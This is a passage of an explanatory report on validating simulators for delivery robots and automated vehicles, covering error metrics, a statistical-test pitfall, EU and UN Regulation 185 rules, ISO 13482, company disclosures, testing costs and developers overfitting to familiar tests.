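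It also describes a five-level scale, borrowed from NASA, for rating how strong the validation is. Level 2 requires most of the important outputs to agree with data from a sufficiently similar system. Level 4 requires all outputs to agree with the real system across its full range of operation in its real environment. A lobby team that had tested only a similar robot in another building would reach level 2 at best.

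One of the suggested measures separates errors of size from errors of timing. The size error is

d = √(Σ y_sim² / Σ y_real²) − 1

where y_sim and y_real are the simulated and real values, such as speed, at matching moments. If the simulated robot is always 10% faster than the real one, d is 0.1, although the correlation between the two speeds is 1. The guidance's printed formula for correlation also has a flaw of its own. It takes the absolute value of the top line, so a simulated robot that sped up exactly when the real one slowed down would score 1 too.

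The guidance describes a statistical test of whether the data contradict the assumption that the simulator is accurate, so a team can pass by collecting very little data. Suppose the simulated robot always stops 40 centimetres from a dummy, and the real one stops at 5, 20 and 35 centimetres in three runs. The real average is only half the simulated distance, but a standard t-test doesn't reject the simulator, because t is −2.3 and rejection with three runs requires a value beyond ±4.3. With 12 runs, the same average and the same spread, t would be −4.6 against a limit of ±2.2, and the simulator would fail. It is safer to require the team to show that the error lies within a stated limit, because a team with too little data couldn't show this.

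*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises the EU rules as general and qualitative, and says that they and four other frameworks assess standalone models better than combinations of models. The criticism is partly fair. The regulation includes validation of the integrated simulator, but only as one option alongside separate checks of the sensors, vehicle and surroundings. A camera model and a braking model could each pass its own check even if their small delays together caused a collision. Ciuffo and colleagues consider both separate and integrated checks necessary for the highest credibility.

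### The UN regulation in 2026

Similar rules are close to taking effect more widely. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two texts on automated driving, a regulation for countries that use type approval and a global technical regulation that other countries can adopt into national law. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria.

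The first text, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of those countries object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027.

Like the EU rules, the UN texts set few fixed limits. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Elliot London, an engineer at the simulator company rFpro, explains in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that manufacturers must document their simulators' limits and numerical errors and explain discrepancies with real results. London says the texts require no specific level of fidelity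 and set only the principle that quality should be proportionate to the risk. rFpro benefits from stricter demands for simulators, but the lack of a fixed standard is consistent with the meeting report.

Officials are still working out how to apply the texts. GlobalAutoRegs records that the UK, in a document prepared for an October 2026 meeting, pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them. The European Commission has also proposed guidance under which authorities could run their confirmatory tests in simulation, within the simulator's stated scope, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This would cost little, but if the authority used the manufacturer's own simulator, a false pass in the original evidence would probably recur in the confirmatory test.

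### Rules for pavement and service robots

None of this applies to the lobby robot, because UN Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light motor vehicles, and the EU regulation also covers motor vehicles. *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that the UN's expert groups have noted only that delivery robots may need a vehicle category in future. Laws that allow delivery robots on pavements typically limit their weight and speed and require them to give way to pedestrians.

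The closest international standard is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots, which include mobile robots that fetch and carry things. It requires the maker to identify hazards, including collisions, reduce the risks and check that the protective measures work. A revision extends the scope to service robots in general, which would fit a commercial delivery robot better. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The 2014 edition has no equivalent of the EU's credibility assessment for simulators.

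A robot maker could therefore follow the 2014 standard without showing that its simulated collisions match real ones. It would still have to show that the brakes and protective stops work, which may matter more for a slow, light machine. The missing comparison becomes a serious problem if the maker uses a low simulated collision count to justify a higher speed or a weaker protective stop.

### What companies publish

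Company accounts of simulator validation can describe the method in detail but omit the most useful numbers. London reports that rFpro has checked its lighting, fog and clouds against theoretical data, and its camera model against both theory and experiments. The company says it documents the tests, known limitations and range of valid settings for each part. But the article gives no error figures and no comparison of simulated and real drives, so a reader can't tell how often a collision in the simulator would also happen on a road.

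Nvidia's *Sim2Val* study published a comparison of simulation with road data, in which simulated and real distances to the nearest vehicle agreed almost perfectly. But it compared only distances and lane position, so it doesn't show how often simulated collisions and passed tests would have had the same outcome on the road.

Manufacturers may have better evidence in their simulation handbooks, which under EU rules they must give to the authority but need not publish. Publishing a table of true alarms, false alarms, true passes and false passes would reveal little about how the software works, but would let outsiders judge the simulator for the first time.

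### Cost, and tests that developers learn to pass

The seven stages require 124 hours of supervised driving, not counting the time to build the replica or rearrange the course. At LoCoBot's pace of six minutes per crossing, the 60 real runs of the paired trials take 6 hours, the 180 test-course runs take 18 and the pilot takes 100. A company that updates its software every week can't repeat all of this for each update.

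A developer need not repeat every test after a change if it can show what the change affects. New wheels require new braking tests, while a new route planner requires another search and some runs on the test course. The EU rules similarly allow manufacturers to reuse results from earlier assessments, and they reserve the full credibility assessment for the models that matter most to safety. However, a developer may wrongly judge a change to be minor. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold takes one line of code, but it changes which objects the robot detects everywhere. Running the same small set of physical tests after every update, regardless of what was supposed to have changed, gives some protection against this mistake.

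If the company moves its robots to a second building, it can reuse much of its evidence about braking and computing delays. But paired runs in a lobby with brick walls don't validate the simulator for a lobby with glass partitions, so the company would need new paired runs at least where the buildings differ.

A more fundamental objection is that developers end up tuning a robot to any test they use often enough, even without intending to. They fix the failures it reveals, and some fixes work only for the test's arrangement of chairs. After six months, a robot might pass 99 of its 100 usual crossings but only 90 of 100 new ones drawn from the same population, and the lower figure better predicts how it will do on the next crossing.

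The usual remedy is to keep some tests secret and use each one only for a final decision. Regulators can also add surprise tests. EU authorities can already demand additional scenarios for self-parking cars, within the system's intended conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering body SAE has proposed that the UN rules let assessors identify situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence, ask for tests of them and vary the tests already done.

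A simulator can easily generate a new set of secret tests for every release, but each physical layout takes hours to build and stops being secret once the developers have studied the robot's failures in it. New simulated tests also come from the same generator as the old ones, so if it never produces a glass door, the developers can't use them to discover that the robot drives into glass doors. The team therefore needs to add hazards from the pilot and from other operators' incidents to the generator and keep some of the resulting tests hidden from the people who write the fixes.
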